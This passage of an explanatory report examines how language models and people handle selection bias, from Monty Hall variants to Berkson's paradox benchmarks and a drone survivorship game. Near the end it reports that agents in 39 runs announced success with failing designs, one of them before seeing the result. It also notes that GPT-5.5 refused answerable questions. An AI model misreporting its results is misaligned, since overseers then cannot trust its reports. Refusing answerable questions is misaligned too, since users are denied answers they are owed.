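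In 100 of 300 games, the contestant's first pick is the golden sheep. The other doors then hide the car and the ordinary sheep, so the host has to show the ordinary one. In another 100 games, the first pick is the ordinary sheep, and the host has to show the golden one, which isn't what happened. In the last 100, the first pick is the car, and the host shows the ordinary sheep about half the time. An ordinary sheep therefore appears in 150 games, and the contestant already has the golden one in 100 of them, so staying wins the golden sheep with probability 2/3.

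| What the contestant wants | Host's rule | Games out of 300 that fit what the contestant saw | Games won by switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car | Avoids the car | 300 | 200 (2/3) |
| The car | Opens a door at random | 200 | 100 (1/2) |
| The golden sheep | Avoids the car | 150 | 50 (1/3) |
| The golden sheep | Opens a door at random | 100 | 50 (1/2) |

Avena and colleagues tested models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.2 but none from Anthropic. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning, and gave each of these 16 configurations every problem four times. Several models wrongly answered "switch", though the paper gives no count. They probably recognised the famous puzzle and repeated its usual answer. This is a form of over-correction, because the models applied a well-known adjustment to a problem that needs a different one.

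Other results in the paper support the same conclusion. The models answered most of the classic paradoxes almost perfectly in their usual wording, but their scores fell by over 20% on average when a new story hid the same structure. Some of the stronger models recognised the original puzzle anyway, so the comparison doesn't cleanly separate memory from reasoning.

The sheep puzzle is one of 20 counterintuitive problems, on which average accuracy was 0.59, compared with 0.96 on 50 textbook exercises. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning did best on the counterintuitive problems, scoring 0.84. Most of these problems don't depend on a selection rule, so the 0.59 average doesn't measure how well models handle selection. Twenty problems are also too few to support the paper's broad conclusion that current models are "not yet genuine probabilistic reasoners", especially when the best model solved most of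 them.

### When the puzzle leaves the rule out

Some puzzles don't say how the evidence came to light, so the answer depends on what the reader assumes. *Formulation of probability theory problem with subtle condition* (2024) gives the example of the Two Child problem, which asks how likely a family with two children is to have two boys, given that one of them is a boy. The answer depends on how the speaker learned about the boy.

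One of the 20 problems in *Counterintuitive problems in discrete probability* (Avena, Bet and Busoni, 2026) has the same difficulty. A thief takes two plants at random from a greenhouse with 51 petunias and 50 orchids, and Bob sees that one of the two is a petunia. The answer key gives the chance that both are petunias as 1/2. This is right if Bob glimpsed one plant and it happened to be a petunia, because 50 of the 100 plants it could have been paired with are also petunias. If Bob had instead asked whether the bag contained any petunias, and the thief had truthfully said yes, the answer would be 1/3, because 1,275 of the 3,825 possible pairs with at least one petunia contain two. The glimpse is the more natural reading, but a model that answered 1/3 might have made a different assumption about how Bob learned of the petunia, rather than a mistake in probability.

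The collection also has a problem in which a suspicious-looking stopping rule does not bias the result. Two holidaymakers go to the sea each day until they have had more calm days than rough ones, or until their 20 days run out. Calm and rough days are equally likely. The expected numbers of calm and rough days are equal, even though the holidaymakers stop as soon as they are ahead. Half of all holidays end after a single calm day, but the rarer holidays in which calm days never outnumber rough ones contain enough extra rough days to offset the extra calm days in the others. A model that adjusts for every stopping rule would get this problem wrong.

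### Examples that seem too neat

People often fill in an unstated selection rule without noticing. Suppose a computer program produces the numbers 2, 16 and 4. Most people would expect it to produce 8 but not 12, because they suspect that the rule is "powers of two". "Even numbers" also fits, but a program that picks from all the even numbers would be unlikely to produce only powers of two.

There are 50 even numbers up to 100 and 7 powers of two (counting 1). If the program picks at random from its category, the probability of any particular list of n numbers is (1/50)ⁿ when the category is even numbers and (1/7)ⁿ when it is powers of two. One example therefore favours powers of two by a factor of about 7, and three examples favour them by a factor of about 364.

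All this depends on how the examples arose. If a user had chosen 2, 16 and 4, and the program had only confirmed that each one fitted, all three confirmations would have been certain under either rule. The same numbers would then give no reason to prefer the narrower rule.

*On Language Models' Sensitivity to Suspicious Coincidences* (Padmanabhan, Misra and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on this game, all now old: GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and three small open models. One version used numbers, for which earlier researchers had collected answers from 606 people, and a similar one used cities. With a plain prompt, the models mostly failed to favour the narrower category as examples accumulated. Llama-3-8B answered "yes" for 85% of the numbers, compared with 24% for people.

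GPT-4o was almost perfect at identifying even numbers, primes and powers of two, so lack of knowledge doesn't explain its weak result. When the prompt listed such properties for every number in the question, GPT-4o's answers closely matched people's. Worked examples that showed reasoning about properties had a similar effect on it. The other models improved less consistently.

The lists of properties contained no information about sampling, so they probably helped by making the model consider the narrow category. It is less clear whether the model then reasoned about how the program chose its examples. Padmanabhan and colleagues didn't vary the sampling rule, and a model with a general preference for narrow categories could do well in their game but would fail if a user had chosen the numbers.

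### How people do

People can also have all the facts they need and not use them. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) had a computer draw six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and paid participants for accurate estimates of the average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the same side of 100 as the guess, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could start.

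In one task, a participant who guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two hidden numbers must be below 100, so each is 50, 70 or 90, with an average of 70. The best estimate is therefore (520 + 140) / 6 = 110, while the naive estimate is 520 / 4 = 130. A control group saw the same four numbers plus two 70s for the hidden ones, so they had the same information without having to infer it. The median answer was 110 in the control group and 120 in the group that had to work out the hidden numbers.

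In this and two similar versions of the experiment, the answers of 60% of participants were best described by either full correction or no correction at all, so the median of 120 doesn't mean that everyone corrected halfway. An on-screen reminder about the numbers they couldn't see cut the neglect by about half. More complicated numbers increased it, even when the hidden number was just as easy to infer. Enke concludes that for many people the hidden numbers never came to mind. In this report's terms, they failed at recognition more than at correction, even though they had just read the selection rule.

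López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022) found in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* that people can do much better. Each participant had a virtual urn that was equally likely to contain 10%, 40% or 60% red balls. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, showed every red one, and showed each blue one with a probability of 10%. Even if only 10% of the balls in the urn were red, about 53% of those shown would therefore be red.

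The study compared three groups of 62 people. One group knew the exact rule, another knew only that some draws were hidden, and the third didn't know that any were hidden. The urn was 60% red a third of the time, and the table shows how often each group guessed that it was.

| What participants knew | Guesses of 60% red |
|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% |
| Some draws are hidden | 53.1% |
| Neither | 56.6% |

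People who knew the exact rule showed no sign of neglect, but a general warning made little difference. The three groups were about equally confident. Many participants without the rule saw samples almost entirely made up of red balls. This should have made them suspicious, because they knew that no urn was more than 60% red, but their confidence rose as the rounds went on.

Participants in both experiments could know the exact rule, but only Enke found neglect among those who knew it, probably because the urn task is easier. Anyone who knows that there were five draws and that every red ball is shown can work out that the hidden balls are all blue, and only has to count the red ones. López-Pérez and colleagues expected people to correct only when the rule is clear and the problem is simple.

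*Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models* (Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter, 2024) argues that models share the human weakness because they learn statistical patterns in text without tracking where the text came from. The paper is theoretical and mainly about training data, so it doesn't show how a model will treat a selection rule in its prompt.

### A survivorship test that may reward the wrong answer

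In 2024, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 human biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They tested for survivorship bias with 1,000 cases set in business decisions. Each case described a pool of good and bad candidates of some kind and a characteristic that might tell them apart. The control version gave the share of each group that had the characteristic. Both shares were between 90% and 95%, so the characteristic was nearly useless for this purpose. The treatment version gave only the share among the good candidates. The model rated the importance of the characteristic on a seven-point scale, and a higher rating in the treatment version than in the control counted as survivorship bias.

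The average score was 0.41, on a scale where 0 means no difference between the versions. Only one of the other 29 biases had a clearly higher average. Scores ranged from −0.01 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 0.00 (Phi-3.5) to 0.79 (GPT-4o) and 0.82 (Llama 3.1 405B). All these models are long out of date, but the design is worth examining because it looks like a natural way to test for survivorship bias.

The problem is that the two versions contain different information. Only the control version includes the figure that shows the characteristic is useless. Without it, a careful analyst wouldn't know whether the characteristic matters and would have no reason to rate it as low as in the control version. The correct response to the treatment version is that nobody can judge the characteristic's importance without looking at the bad candidates, but the model has to choose a number from the scale.

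The survey's usual formula scores bias as the difference between the two ratings divided by the larger one. An analyst who rated the characteristic 1 in the control version, where it is clearly useless, and 4, the midpoint, in the treatment version would score (4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75. That would count as more biased than 18 of the 20 models. A model that ignored the figure for the bad candidates and gave a rating of 6 both times would score 0, which counts as no bias.

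High scores may therefore partly reflect good use of the comparison in the control version, and low scores may reflect a failure to use it. Several of the weaker models scored near 0 while GPT-4o and the largest Llama scored highest, which fits this explanation, but the averages alone can't confirm it. The test shows that many models rated the characteristic as more important when they lacked the comparison, but it doesn't isolate survivorship bias. Enke avoided this problem by giving both groups the same information and changing only whether they had to infer part of it.

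### Explaining away

Suppose a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could have caused it. A sensible person who learns that the sprinkler was on becomes less confident that it rained. This is called explaining away. Rain and sprinklers may be unrelated in general, but once we know the lawn is wet, learning that one occurred makes the other less likely.

*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 university students on problems of this type. In one problem, high urbanisation and low interest in religion can each cause high social mobility, and the task is to judge how likely one cause is, given the effect and whether the other cause is present. GPT-4o showed the strongest explaining away (judging one cause less likely when the other is present), followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro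 judged one cause more likely when the other was present.

A larger study followed in February 2026. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, gave the same tasks to more than 20 models and measured explaining away as

P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2 absent) − P(cause 1 | effect, cause 2 present)

The students' value was about 0.1, and most models' values were much higher. Irrelevant text in the prompt weakened the effect in many models, and step-by-step reasoning largely restored it. Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed under any of these conditions.

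A higher value isn't necessarily better, because the problems don't specify how common the causes are or how strongly they act. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If each produces the effect 80% of the time and nothing else does, the correct value is about 0.45. If each produces it only 50% of the time and unmentioned factors produce it in 30% of cases, the correct value is about 0.12, close to the students' value. Dettki and colleagues found that most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones, while people allowed more for others. Earlier research suggests that people explain away too weakly, but these tasks can't show that the models explain away by the right amount.

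Berkson's paradox has the same structure, except that nobody mentions the effect. For the gout and arthritis clinic in the first section, the measure above would be 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Someone who knows that a patient attends the clinic can explain away one illness with the other. A person reading only the clinic's charts has the same information, but the charts don't list attendance as a fact about each patient, because they include only patients who attend.

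The prompts in both studies state that the effect has occurred. They therefore test whether a model can draw the right conclusion from that fact, but not whether it would notice, without being told, that a table of patients includes only people who came to the clinic.

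## Selection bias in data tables, with and without hints

The puzzles in the previous section mostly state how the evidence was obtained. A spreadsheet usually comes with column names and a question, and the person who sends it may not know that the data was filtered. The model then has to think of the relevant statistics by itself and apply them to the numbers.

### Knowing the statistics

Language models already do well on many statistics problems. *StatEval* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) collects 22,262 problems from textbooks, exams and courses, and 84,179 proof tasks from papers in six leading journals. The revised version tests eight models on a sample of both. On 1,000 textbook-level problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 90.8%, GPT-5.4 87.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 87.2%. Scores were lower on proofs of 300 recent theorems, where GPT-5.4 did best, with 61.7% overall and 51.3% when it had to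 construct the whole proof without intermediate results. Newer models have since replaced these, so the proof scores probably understate what models can now do.

High scores on such problems don't show that a model will notice a filter, because each problem includes its assumptions. The software that built StatEval gathers definitions and conditions from across a paper into the problem text, then checks that everything the proof needs is there. This is sensible in a test of mathematical reasoning, since a solver shouldn't have to guess what a symbol means. But an analyst with a spreadsheet has to work out which assumptions hold, and selection problems go unnoticed at that step.

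One of the proofs is about what selection can hide. It requires constructing a population in which a treatment does not help on average, but whose observed data look exactly like those from a different distribution. A model's first attempt matched the observed data but didn't prove that the treatment had no average benefit. The model completed the proof when it had related proofs to consult. As with the clinic questionnaire in the first section, different underlying facts could produce the same data, but here the prompt specified that selection was at issue and how strong it could be.

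### Two diseases in a hospital

The clinic in the first section saw everyone with gout or arthritis and nobody else. Real hospitals are less tidy. Take the same population of 10,000, with two independent diseases, A and B, that each affect one person in ten, but suppose that the local hospital admits 10% of people with neither disease, 40% of those with one, and 60% of those with both. (The 60% follows if A, B and everything else each send people to hospital independently.)

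| | Population | Admission rate | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| A only | 900 | 40% | 360 |
| B only | 900 | 40% | 360 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 10% | 810 |

In the population, 10% of people have B whether or not they have A. Among inpatients, 14.3% of people with A have B (60 of 420), compared with 30.8% of people without A (360 of 1,170). Someone who sees only the 1,590 inpatient records could easily conclude that A protects against B.

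Inverse probability weighting would recover the population counts, but the inpatient records don't contain the admission rates it needs. Write p for the admission rate of each group. The odds ratio, which is the odds of having B among people with A divided by the odds among people without A, changes as follows:

odds ratio among inpatients = odds ratio in the population × (p_both × p_neither) / (p_A only × p_B only)

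An odds ratio of 1 means no association. Here the population value is 1 and the second factor is (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.4 × 0.4), so the inpatients have an odds ratio of 0.375.

Now suppose a second hospital admits 10% of people with neither disease, 20% with one and 40% with both. Each disease still makes admission more likely, but the second factor is exactly 1, so selection doesn't distort the odds ratio. If this hospital had the same 1,590 inpatients, A and B would be negatively related in the population it serves. This matched pair of hospitals shows that even after recognising a possible Berkson's paradox, a model needs information about admissions to determine whether the association is false.

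### From a named pitfall to no hint

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, tested whether models avoid errors of this kind when nobody points them out. Their benchmark, CausalPitfalls, has 15 challenges and 75 simulated datasets, five per challenge, each with more than 500 rows. The challenges include Berkson's paradox and Simpson's paradox. In Simpson's paradox, an association in the pooled data reverses within every subgroup. For example, a drug may harm both young and old patients but look helpful overall, because young patients recover more often anyway and are more likely to take it. Age is then a confounder, meaning that it affects both who takes the drug and who recovers.

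Each challenge has five versions of its question, from "very easy" to "very hard". Du and colleagues tested ten models in two ways. In the first, the model received the raw data and answered without code. In the second, it received the column names and ten rows, wrote Python code to analyse the full file, and interpreted the output. The table shows the percentage of available marks for o4-mini, the best of the ten, and for GPT-4.1. The descriptions of the hints come from the questions on Simpson's paradox.

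| Question | o4-mini, no code | o4-mini, code | GPT-4.1, no code | GPT-4.1, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy: names the confounder, the paradox and ways to adjust | 60.7 | 56.7 | 38.0 | 57.8 |
| Easy: names the confounder and the paradox | 54.1 | 49.7 | 33.9 | 46.5 |
| Medium: mentions "relevant confounders" and asks for adjusted effects with uncertainty | 48.1 | 49.4 | 33.6 | 46.5 |
| Hard: mentions "potential confounders" | 30.7 | 34.3 | 17.3 | 24.3 |
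| Very hard: no hint | 17.8 | 32.8 | 7.7 | 19.7 |

As the hints disappeared, o4-mini's score fell from 60.7% to 17.8% when it answered directly and from 56.7% to 32.8% when it used code. The average over all ten models fell from 35.1% to 8.4% for direct answers and from 37.6% to 14.3% with code.

These averages cover all 15 challenges, most of which don't involve selection. The fall in scores also probably doesn't come entirely from models failing to recognise the pitfall. The easier questions list much of what a good answer should contain, such as adjusted effects, a measure of uncertainty and a recommendation, and several of the marking schemes give marks for these. A model could understand the problem equally well at every level and still lose marks on the harder questions, which are shorter, because it gave shorter answers.

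The scores support this. If the other challenges follow the wording for Simpson's paradox, the medium questions omit the name of the pitfall, and the hard questions also omit the list of things to report but keep the general mention of confounders. Scores barely changed between easy and medium, except for a six-point drop for o4-mini without code. The largest drop in all four columns came between medium and hard.

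Programs failed most often on the very easy questions, which ask for the most elaborate analysis. These failures may have lowered the scores at the top of the table and made the fall in scores with code look smaller than it was.

### The scores for Berkson's paradox

The main results combine Berkson's and Simpson's paradoxes in one category, but the appendix gives each its own score.

| Model | Berkson, no code | Berkson, code | Simpson, no code | Simpson, code |
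|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 36.0 | 48.0 | 46.9 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 15.2 | 18.4 | 36.6 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 8.8 | 32.0 | 25.7 | 62.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.2 | 18.4 | 30.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.4 | 18.4 | 33.7 | 56.0 |
| Average of all ten models | 10.8 | 17.3 | 30.6 | 40.8 |

All ten models did worse on Berkson's paradox than on Simpson's, with and without code, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret because the two marking schemes differ. The scores also pool the five difficulty levels, so they can't show how much hints helped with Berkson's paradox, only that most models did badly even with the hinted questions included.

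The samples are small too. Without code, every score for Berkson's paradox is a multiple of 0.8%, which fits 25 answers each marked out of five. If so, GPT-4.1 scored 11 out of 125 and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 8, so the order of the weaker models means little.

### What an answer needs for full marks

To get full marks on the Berkson task, an answer must propose the right causal structure, state the assumption that the two diseases are independent, suggest a valid correction such as inverse probability weighting, and conclude that no true association remains. An answer that only identifies the collider gets partial credit.

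A careful statistician could lose marks under this scheme. Given the 1,590 inpatients above and no admission rates, the best answer is that the records can't show whether the diseases are related in the population, but that answer includes neither a correction nor a conclusion of independence. A model, meanwhile, could earn most of the marks without looking at the data, by recalling the textbook example from column names such as "Disease A", "Disease B" and "Hospitalization".

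The task also may not test whether a model can notice that people are missing from the data. In the benchmark's example, hospitalisation is a yes-or-no column. If the table includes people who were not hospitalised, comparing the two diseases across all rows gives the right answer, and the mistake is to control for hospitalisation as if it were a confounder. A model might avoid that mistake and still fail to realise that another table contains only inpatients.

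The two diseases are independent by design, so "no true association" is always the right conclusion and the task can't detect over-correction. A separate example from Du and colleagues suggests that over-correction is a real risk. They gave several models real figures on research grants in the Netherlands and asked whether they showed bias in favour of men. Every model got it wrong, either by attributing the raw differences to gender or by citing Simpson's paradox. A proper analysis finds neither Simpson's paradox nor statistical evidence of bias in any discipline.

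GPT-4o, an older model, marked the benchmark answers, and three doctoral students in statistics checked its marking by marking 150 of them. Their average mark differed from GPT-4o's by 11% of the maximum overall, and by 8% in the category that contains the two paradoxes. That is reasonable agreement for a single answer, but 8 points is large relative to the average score of 10.8% on Berkson's paradox, though errors in both directions would partly cancel out in the averages. The students used the same marking scheme, so the check doesn't address the problems with the scheme itself.

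All ten models are obsolete. They were limited to 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, and in the code condition they had only one attempt at the analysis. Current agents can look at a table, run an analysis, and look again.

### Newer agents with real and simulated tables

A weakness of benchmarks for such agents is that a correct answer may not come from the data. *DSGym* (2026) withheld the data files and found that accuracy fell by only 40.5% on the QRData benchmark and 44.4% on DiscoveryBench. Agents can apparently often guess the answer from the question's wording or remember a public dataset.

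Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *SleuthBench* by planting new patterns in public tables. They gave six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, a Python tool and tables of 1,000 rows. One of their 17 question types involves values missing not at random. For these questions, a program moves rows from one end of the outcome's range into a new category with a neutral label. In a table of house prices, for example, it might replace the districts of the most expensive houses with an unexplained code.

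Each question has a technical and a business wording. For the planted code, the technical wording reveals that one label stands for missing values and asks which label shows missingness that depends on the outcome. The business wording asks only which category has unusual outcomes, so a model can answer it without realising that anything is missing. SleuthBench uses the same business wording for tables in which a category really does have unusual outcomes. A model could therefore name the right category in both kinds of table without distinguishing a real difference from a missing-value code. It also doesn't have to correct an estimate in either case.

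The six models answered 83.8% of all data-quality questions correctly, but Jia and colleagues give no separate score for this type. Their comparison of wordings is more useful because it tests whether newer models still depend on hints. On questions about how columns affect the outcome, where the technical wording often names the pattern, accuracy was 51.0% with the technical wording and 32.8% with the business one. On data-quality questions, accuracy was higher with the business wording, at 86.8% against 80.7%. Some of the business wordings reveal more, such as that somebody has already marked the suspect records in a yes-or-no column. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did better with the business wording overall, by 87.1% to 72.9%. So newer models can still depend on technical cues, but not all of them do, and not on every kind of question.

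*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests models on colliders directly. It pairs simulated data with a written story that implies which variables affect which. In the more realistic of its two exams, two of the 100 tasks name a collider and concern the false association created by holding it fixed. Over three runs, ten of twelve models scored 100% on these tasks and the other two scored 83.3%. Two tasks are very few, but the result fits the strong explaining away that Dettki and colleagues found in most models when the prompt stated the shared effect.

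A model doesn't have to recognise a collider that has been named for it. CausalDS doesn't filter out any rows, and is difficult because measurements are noisy and some causes are unrecorded. In a test based on the hospital table, rows would be deleted according to a rule, and the model would then answer an ordinary question about the whole population. Neither CausalDS nor SleuthBench does this.

CausalDS does test whether models decline to give an estimate that the data can't support, a skill that selection problems often require. In one scene, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and unrecorded soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. The right response is to say that the data don't identify the average effect of irrigation on erosion.

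In several tasks that ask models to diagnose bias, the effect cannot be identified. GPT-6 Astra answered all of these correctly, GPT-5.5 77.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 11.1%, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 answered none correctly. Judging by the percentages, each model probably gave only about nine answers. Leban and colleagues also score every case across the exam in which a model should have abstained or did abstain. GPT-6 Astra made the right choice in 95.8% of these, Claude Opus 4.8 in 60.4% and Kimi K3 in 34.4%.

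Most errors in that exam were estimates given when none was justified. In the harder exam, though, GPT-5.5 refused answerable questions more often than it answered questions it should have refused.

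## Experiments in which agents can inspect only survivors

Abraham Wald had damage records only for bombers that came back, so he had to assume that enemy hits fell evenly over a plane. Otherwise, a part with few holes could have been one that enemy fire seldom hit. Casselman points out in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that Wald's memoranda contain estimates but no advice to the military about where to put armour, although he gives such advice in the popular story.

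*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on a similar problem. An agent designs drones, sends them into a hostile canyon, and sees component damage only on those that return. Unlike a model given a fixed table, the agent can run experiments to check whether its data are biased.

### Why broken antennas come home

The agent sets an armour value from 0 to 50 for each of seven drone components, including the engine, wings and antenna. In the antenna scenario, a working antenna emits a signal that helps the enemy find the drone. Storms occur on 80% of flights and can break the antenna, making the drone much harder to detect. Survivors therefore tend to have broken antennas.

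Suppose that 100 drones fly and storms break the antennas of 50. Of those 50, 45 return, compared with 15 of the 50 whose antennas still work. Of the 60 survivors, 45 have a broken antenna, so a designer who looks only at them may decide to strengthen the antenna. But drones with a broken antenna survived 90% of the time, compared with only 30% for those with a working one. The designer can't make that comparison without knowing how many of the 40 lost drones had broken antennas.

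The simulator uses a simple rule for the antenna's condition. If a storm does damage d and the antenna has armour x, its remaining health is

h = max(0, 50 − d + min(3.5x, 0.8d))

While the antenna works, the probability of detection is a baseline plus 0.75 × h/50, where h is the antenna's remaining health. At h = 0, the probability falls to 30% of the baseline. A storm that does 50 points of damage disables an antenna without armour. With 5 points of armour, the antenna keeps 17.5 points of health, which adds 26 percentage points to the probability of detection. With 10 points of armour, the increase is more than 52 percentage points. The best setting is no armour, and Chen and colleagues calculate that about 82% of drones then survive.

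*Are frontier LLMs ready to be AI scientists?* (2026), an article from MBZUAI, the university that led the project, compares this trap to Wald's bombers. With Wald's reasoning, the agent can conclude that the antenna doesn't need more armour, because drones can survive damage that is common among survivors. But to discover that the antenna needs less armour, the agent has to work out that the damage helps, or try reducing the armour.

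### What Wald knew about the missing planes

Wald knew how many aircraft had set out, an important figure that the drone designer lacks at the start. In an example from Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), a reprint of his wartime memoranda, 400 planes leave on a mission. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 60 return with one to five hits, and 20 never return.

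He assumed that enemy hits caused all the losses and that every hit was equally likely to bring a plane down, however many it had already taken. Write q for the probability of surviving a hit, and aᵢ for the share of all 400 planes that returned with i hits. Then

a₁/q + a₂/q² + a₃/q³ + a₄/q⁴ + a₅/q⁵ = 1 − a₀

Dividing by a power of q scales up each group of survivors to allow for similar planes that crashed, much as inverse probability weighting does. With Wald's figures, the equation is

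0.08/q + 0.05/q² + 0.01/q³ + 0.005/q⁴ + 0.005/q⁵ = 0.20

and q is about 0.851. Each hit therefore had about a 15% chance of bringing the plane down, although no plane with a fatal hit was available to inspect.

Wald's lost planes were censored, because he knew how many there were. The drone agent usually starts with a truncated archive, which contains only successful past flights and doesn't give the number of failures. Once the agent sends out its own drones, it learns how many return, so it can compare the survival rates of different designs fairly without seeing a wreck. An agent could therefore win by trying several antenna settings and counting the drones that return, without thinking about selection.

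### Two hundred drones and one final design

The agent can use 200 drones in up to ten deployments. It then submits one final design, which is tested on 1,000 drones, and a short report explaining its choice. A survival rate of 75% counts as a win in 13 of the 14 scenarios. The threshold is 55% in the other scenario, which adds noisy weather readings.

Six scenarios use the antenna trap and seven use a "deployment zone" trap. In the zone trap, drones fail more often at low altitude, which makes a stronger engine look useful. The real cause is radio interference, which is worst at low altitude and initially hidden from the agent. The best design adds shielding and a signal filter.

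Chen and colleagues ran 30 models three times on each scenario in each of two modes. In the agentic mode, the model works in steps, explains its reasoning before each action, and has to deploy at least one drone before submitting. In the prompting mode, it gets one turn to write a program that analyses the data and submits a design.

On the project's website, Chen and colleagues replay two runs. In one, the agent flew the archive's standard design as a control. The archive showed only successful flights, but just 40% of the new drones returned, so the agent concluded that the archive was biased. It then tried an antenna without armour, saw 85% of the batch return, and won with 92.6% returning in the final flight. In the other run, on a variant with a more misleading archive, the agent concluded from the archive that antenna armour improved survival. It never tried an armour value below 20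 and submitted a design with 40. In its best batch, 60% of the drones returned, but only 34.4% of the final fleet did.

Flying the standard design again is an easy and general way to check for selection. If the archive were representative, the new flights would have succeeded about as often as the archived ones.

### How the models scored

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average in the agentic mode, at 68.0%, compared with calculated optima of 78–85%. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with a single prompt, at 68.6%. The table compares the agents with simple strategies.

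| Strategy | Average survival |
|---|---|
| Submit the starting design unchanged | 49.0% |
| Choose every armour value at random | 52.0% |
| Put maximum armour everywhere | 52.7% |
| Make ten random deployments, then have a model choose a design | 57.5% |
| Weakest agent (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) | 49.5% |
| Best agent (Claude Opus 4.5) | 68.0% |

More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.5, which averaged 66.8% with standard reasoning effort, 67.8% with high effort and 65.4% with the highest. These differences are small compared with the variation between repeated runs. Better software around the model made more difference. When Chen and colleagues ran five models in a coding-agent framework, the models averaged 67.4%, compared with 60.5% in the agentic mode. GPT-5.2 gained 13.9 points, so some of the weaker scores reflect the set-up as much as the model.

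The overall averages also understate how well the best models handled the survivorship problem. In two scenarios, conditions change between the exploration stage and the final flight, so a design that did well in testing can fail. Each of the 30 models averaged between 31% and 35% in one of these, and none averaged more than 33% in the other. Without these two scenarios, Claude Opus 4.5's average rises from 68.0% to 74.4%. Across the six antenna scenarios, it averaged 79.0%, and GPT-5.5 with high effort averaged 80.8%, close to the stated optimum of 82%.

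Grok 4.1 Fast exceeded that optimum on one antenna variant, averaging 92.6%, so the optimum isn't a strict ceiling. The antenna average also includes a control scenario without selection and a variant whose starting design is good enough to win. On the basic antenna trap, the 30 models averaged 67.2%.

The zone scenarios lowered the averages further, but they are a weak test of causal reasoning. Putting maximum armour everywhere wins four of the six that don't involve a change in conditions, with about 78% survival. The agents averaged 60% to 71% on those six, so many of them did worse than a rule that ignores all the data.

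### The effect of the archive

Chen and colleagues report that removing selection raised average survival from 63.8% to 72.5% for agents and from 65.4% to 72.6% for single prompts. Each figure is an average over the antenna and zone traps, in either their basic versions or their versions without selection. Both traps also have a version with no archive, which helps explain the gain.

| What the model starts with | Antenna, agents | Antenna, single prompt | Zone, agents | Zone, single prompt |
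|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive biased towards survivors | 67.2% | 70.2% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| No archive | 71.3% | 69.8% | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| Archive from balanced sampling | 74.3% | 73.9% | 70.8% | 71.3% |

Agents did about four points better with no archive than with the biased one. A balanced archive added another three points on the antenna trap and 6.5 on the zone trap. The reported gain therefore combines the effect of removing misleading data with the effect of adding useful data. Four points is probably a better estimate than 8.7 of how much selection misleads agents.

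The antenna columns are also better evidence than the zone columns. CausalGame's *Documentation* lists the basic zone trap as having selection but no hidden confounder, yet describes an unseen zone that determines both altitude and interference. The zone is therefore a hidden common cause, and an agent that fully understood survivorship could still fail there. Other variants deliberately combine selection with hidden causes, and the weather scenario adds measurement noise.

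### Does the bias grow from one deployment to the next?

Removing selection improved agents' results by 8.7 points and single-prompt results by 7.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents gained more because an agent that starts with biased data may choose its first experiments badly, learn little from them, and then choose the next ones badly too.

That difference of 1.5 points is weak evidence. Its standard error is at least 1.2 points, by a rough calculation from the published variation between runs, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference comes entirely from the antenna trap, because single prompts gained slightly more than agents on the zone trap. The two modes also differ in their tools, their instructions and whether the model has to experiment, and Chen and colleagues warn against treating the comparison as controlled.

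The versions without an archive offer better support. Removing the biased archive improved agents' results by about four points on both traps, but changed the single-prompt results by −0.4 and +1.6 points. The archive therefore seems to have harmed agents' results more. This could still happen without compounding if an agent forms a wrong belief at the start and keeps it.

Results from a variant designed to make the archive more misleading suggest that bias does not compound, since compounding should make agents do especially badly there. Agents averaged 71.1% on the antenna version, seven points more than single prompts, although they were 1.5 points behind on the zone version. Researchers could settle the question by keeping the mode fixed, varying only the first few observations, and measuring whether the gap between the groups widens with each deployment.

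### Good designs that agents abandoned

Repeated experiments can create a selection problem of their own. Suppose an agent tests ten designs on 20 drones each, and every design has a true survival rate of 60%. On average, the best batch will have a survival rate of about 76%, because the samples are small and the agent has picked the luckiest of the ten. An agent that submits this design will expect to pass the 75% threshold, but only about 60% of its final fleet will return.

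Chen and colleagues looked at runs in which survival reached 75–85% during exploration. When the agent's report got full marks for causal reasoning, the final design did 3.0 points better than it had during exploration. In the other runs, it did 4.5 points worse. An agent that understands why a design works has a reason besides one good batch to trust it, but the comparison can't show that understanding caused the difference.

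In 39 of roughly 2,500 runs across the two modes, the agent announced success with a design that clearly missed the threshold. GLM-4.7 did so before seeing the final result, which was 50.1%.

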